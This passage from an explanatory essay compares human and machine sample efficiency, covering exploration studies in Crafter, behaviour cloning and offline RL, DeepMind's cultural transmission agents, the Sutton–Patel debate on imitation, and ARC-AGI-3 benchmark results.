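On a typical game in this set, an agent that learns from scratch now does about as well after two hours as a person does, so poor algorithms must have caused a good part of the gap that Tsividis and colleagues found. But the benchmark leaves out games that require advanced exploration or a long memory, where human knowledge probably helps most. EfficientZero V2 also still does badly on some long games with rare rewards.

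Byrnes objects to counting only real play, since these agents also practise on replayed or imagined games. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program, had needed only 100 real games and played its other 40 million inside its own model, he would still count the 40 million. People rehearse in their heads too, but he argues that they pay little attention to the world while doing it, so rehearsal replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

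### Exploring without a teacher

People can learn quickly even when nobody sets them a goal. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026, PNAS) compared adults, children and RL agents in Crafter, the simplified Minecraft in which automatic curricula helped agents so much. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 watched a short video about the buttons, then played for up to 20 minutes with no instructions about what to aim for and no visible score. Each agent played for a million steps.

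Agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions as people to perform similarly. A million steps would take a person about 56 hours at the players' pace of about five steps per second. Adults did better on all five measures of exploration than agents rewarded for novelty or variety. An agent rewarded for the game's own achievements, such as collecting materials and making tools, matched adults on one measure, the average share of achievements earned per game.

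Part of the difference may lie in how people explore. The variety of situations that players reached rose quickly and then levelled off, while their influence over the game grew steadily. Lidayan and colleagues conclude that novelty may be a better guide early on, and control later. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who stated more goals aloud tended to unlock more achievements (a correlation of 0.8), but the sample is too small for this to be more than suggestive.

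These players had no teacher and no staged lessons, so neither can explain their lead over the agents. They did have prior knowledge, since 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft. The agents had the advantage of receiving a label for each square of the map, so they didn't have to learn to recognize what was there. But a child already expects to get wood from a tree, while an agent has to find this out by trying.

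### Learning from recorded demonstrations

In imitation learning, an agent learns a policy from recorded examples of someone else doing the task. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats this as supervised learning. The designer records $N$ pairs of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the expert took there, and trains the policy $\pi$ to minimise

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

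The loss falls as the policy gives the expert's actions higher probability. The agent doesn't need a reward, so sparse rewards are no obstacle.

The weakness of behaviour cloning is that the policy drifts away from the expert's behaviour. An expert driver stays in the lane, so the recordings rarely show how to recover from the edge of the road. When the cloned policy makes a small mistake, it reaches a state that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another.

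Suppose the policy errs on 1% of steps. If it recovered immediately, it would spend about one step in 100 off course. If it can never recover, it spends on average about 37 of the first 100 steps off course and about 114 of the first 200, so doubling the length of the task roughly triples the time off course.

The usual remedy is to let the policy act, ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, and train on those answers as well. Human pupils get this kind of correction all the time from coaches who watch them play and comment on their mistakes. The method requires an expert who is available throughout training, whereas learning from recordings doesn't.

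If the recordings include rewards, the agent can also learn which recorded actions worked well, without any further play. This is called offline RL, and it only sometimes beats behaviour cloning. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), an offline method called conservative Q-learning had a normalised score of 1.19 on the Atari game Bank Heist, against 0.84 for behaviour cloning. It lost on Battle Zone, 0.97 to 1.09, and tied on Alien. Another offline method, batch-constrained Q-learning, scored about zero on Bank Heist.

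Demonstrations also work as a first stage before RL. They can supply starting points near the goal, as in the backward curricula for robots, or a first policy for the agent to improve. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from the equivalent of 18 years of human games and then 13,300 years of games against itself. Few people could play at its level, but a person can become competitive in well under a year of play.

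Recorded video is a looser kind of demonstration, closer to what people get when they watch someone else. A video of Minecraft shows what happened but not which keys the player pressed. Dreamer 4, a 2025 agent, first learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play to predict how the game responds, then practised entirely inside that learned model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game, and it did much better than earlier agents that learned from about 100 times as much recorded play. It gained most of its ability to predict the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the key presses.

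However, an earlier version, DreamerV3, obtained diamonds from scratch without demonstrations or a curriculum. The learning-progress curriculum that helped other agents reach diamonds may therefore have made up for a weaker learning algorithm.

### Following an expert in the same world

Behaviour cloning copies an expert during training. People can also do a new thing after watching someone else do it once. DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) trained agents to do this in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*.

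Each task took place in a new 3D landscape with coloured spheres. An agent earned a point for each sphere it entered in the right order and lost a point for a wrong one, but it was not told the order. With five spheres, a random guess at the order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. A scripted expert that knew the order moved through the same landscape, and the agent could learn the order by following it.

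To measure how much the agent learned from the expert, the team compared its score with the expert present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), present for the first half only ($A_{\text{half}}$) and absent ($A_{\text{solo}}$), relative to the expert's own score $E$:

$$CT = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Suppose the expert scores 20 and the agent scores 0 alone. An agent that follows perfectly but forgets the route scores 20 when the expert is present throughout and 10 when the expert is present for half the time, so its $CT$ is 0.75. An agent that remembers the route scores 20 both times, so its $CT$ is 1. An agent that ignores the expert has a $CT$ of 0.

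In small, flat landscapes, the agents went through four phases. They wandered, then learned to follow the expert, then learned to remember the route after the expert had gone. Finally, they learned to work out the order by experiment, and $CT$ fell back towards zero while their scores kept rising. The team never saw agents learn to experiment this way without first learning to follow. Watching an expert thus worked as an early stage in a curriculum, and the agents eventually no longer needed the expert.

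The ability took a lot of engineering. Agents trained without an expert, without memory or without an extra objective that made them track the expert's position could not solve even part of the task. Agents whose expert was always present during training learned faster but could not carry on alone.

Harder landscapes also required variety and a curriculum. The team's program widened the range of tasks when $CT$ rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when $CT$ fell below 0.75. Without variety, agents hardly learned. Agents trained on tasks sampled uniformly from a fixed range kept up with those trained with the automatic curriculum on only some tests. The agents with the curriculum had the best scores and the highest $CT$, averaged over ten runs. A curriculum can therefore help an agent learn how to learn from others.

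The final agent reached a $CT$ of 0.85 in new landscapes without obstacles, with four spheres and a recorded human as the expert. It learned each new route with its weights fixed, holding the route in its memory, much as a language model learns from examples in its input. This is the closest counterpart to how the Frostbite players learned from watching a video. But the agent needed about 100 hours of training before it began to learn from the expert, and it learned only routes, while the people applied a general ability to a game they had never seen.

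### Sutton and Patel on imitation

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, denies that imitation is basic to human learning. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he argues that infants mainly try things and see what happens. In his view, examples of the right behaviour never occur in nature, only actions and their consequences. If he is right, training large language models first to imitate text is the wrong approach.

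The interviewer, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, points out in his reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, that nobody invents their own language or legal system, and that most technical knowledge took thousands of people to build up and pass on. He accepts that people don't learn these things by predicting the next word. But he treats imitation and RL as continuous with each other, and describes imitation as RL with one-token episodes.

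A short calculation shows how far he is right. Suppose a model gives probability $p$ to the word that the human author actually wrote. In RL, the model would pick a word and earn 1 if it matched and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is $p$. The gradients for the two methods are

$$\text{imitation: } \nabla \log p \qquad\qquad \text{RL: } \nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

Imitation and RL push the weights in the same direction, but the average RL update is only $p$ times as large, where $p$ is the probability that the model tries the right word. This hardly matters when $p$ is 0.9, but when $p$ is 0.001, the average RL update is a thousandth of the size, because the model almost never tries the right word and so almost never receives the reward. Imitation avoids this problem of sparse rewards, so it helps most where the learner would rarely succeed by itself.

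The calculation doesn't address Sutton's main point, which is about where the reward comes from. In imitation, the "right" action is whatever a person did, while in RL the environment's reward determines it. An imitator can't discover from the data that the person was wrong. Patel concedes this but argues that imitation is still a good way to start. Models that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad learned from checkable results, but they could not have begun that training without first learning from human text. He also notes that AlphaZero, which learned without human games, became stronger than AlphaGo, which began with them. On that view, demonstrations, like many curricula, help a learner get started but matter less to its final skill.

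Much of the disagreement about people comes from using "imitation" in two senses. An agent that learns by behaviour cloning receives the expert's actions as commands for its own controls. A child who watches someone tie a shoelace has to work out how to move her own hands to do the same, a difficulty psychologists call the correspondence problem. Byrnes, who also denies that the brain has "true" imitative learning, seems to be using the word in the first sense.

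Sutton's account fits what infants learn about objects, which nobody demonstrates to them. It is much less convincing for older learners, because adults who watched 86 seconds of Frostbite clearly used what they saw.

### Language models and the work of other people

A language model's pretraining is behaviour cloning on human writing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the text. In that sense, language models learn far more from others than any person does. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people take in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is very roughly 100,000 to a million times as many.

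People therefore gain more than machines do from each example that others provide, but in total, language models depend more on what people have done than any human learner does.

Whether counting words is fair to the models is also disputed. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that a child's words come with years of sight, sound and touch, which may amount to as much data as the text a model reads. Byrnes and Patel both reply that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent, which is a strong argument against giving much weight to the amount of sensory data. Patel also doubts that evolution was equivalent to pretraining, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes and a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more probably supplied good learning rules and goals, which would still be an inheritance that an untrained network lacks.

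Prior knowledge, whatever its source, lets current models learn some new tasks as quickly as people do. The games in the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), however, are unfamiliar and have no instructions, numbers, letters or cultural symbols. They are designed to rely on only the most general prior knowledge, about objects, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. People can solve all of the games, while the best models scored below 1% in March 2026.

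Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. In another run, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize first used a higher bar, the second-best player, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky choice could decide that comparison.

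The model's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. It may also have been trained on similar puzzles. The benchmark's designers believe developers trained earlier models on many puzzles like those in the benchmark's previous versions.

The games are also curricula. Each has at least six levels, the first is deliberately easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. People and models both played the levels in that order, so the results don't show how much either gained from the ordering.

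The model learned these games in context, without any change to its weights. Training a new skill into the weights is still slow. Patel observes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, while developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have, and RL then generates hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem. Prior knowledge can't fully explain that difference, because the models already have a great deal of it.

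A direct test of the claim about watching would show people and a pretrained model the same short demonstration of an unfamiliar game, then measure how much better each played with it than without it. The Frostbite experiment did this with people, but none of these studies repeated it with a language model.
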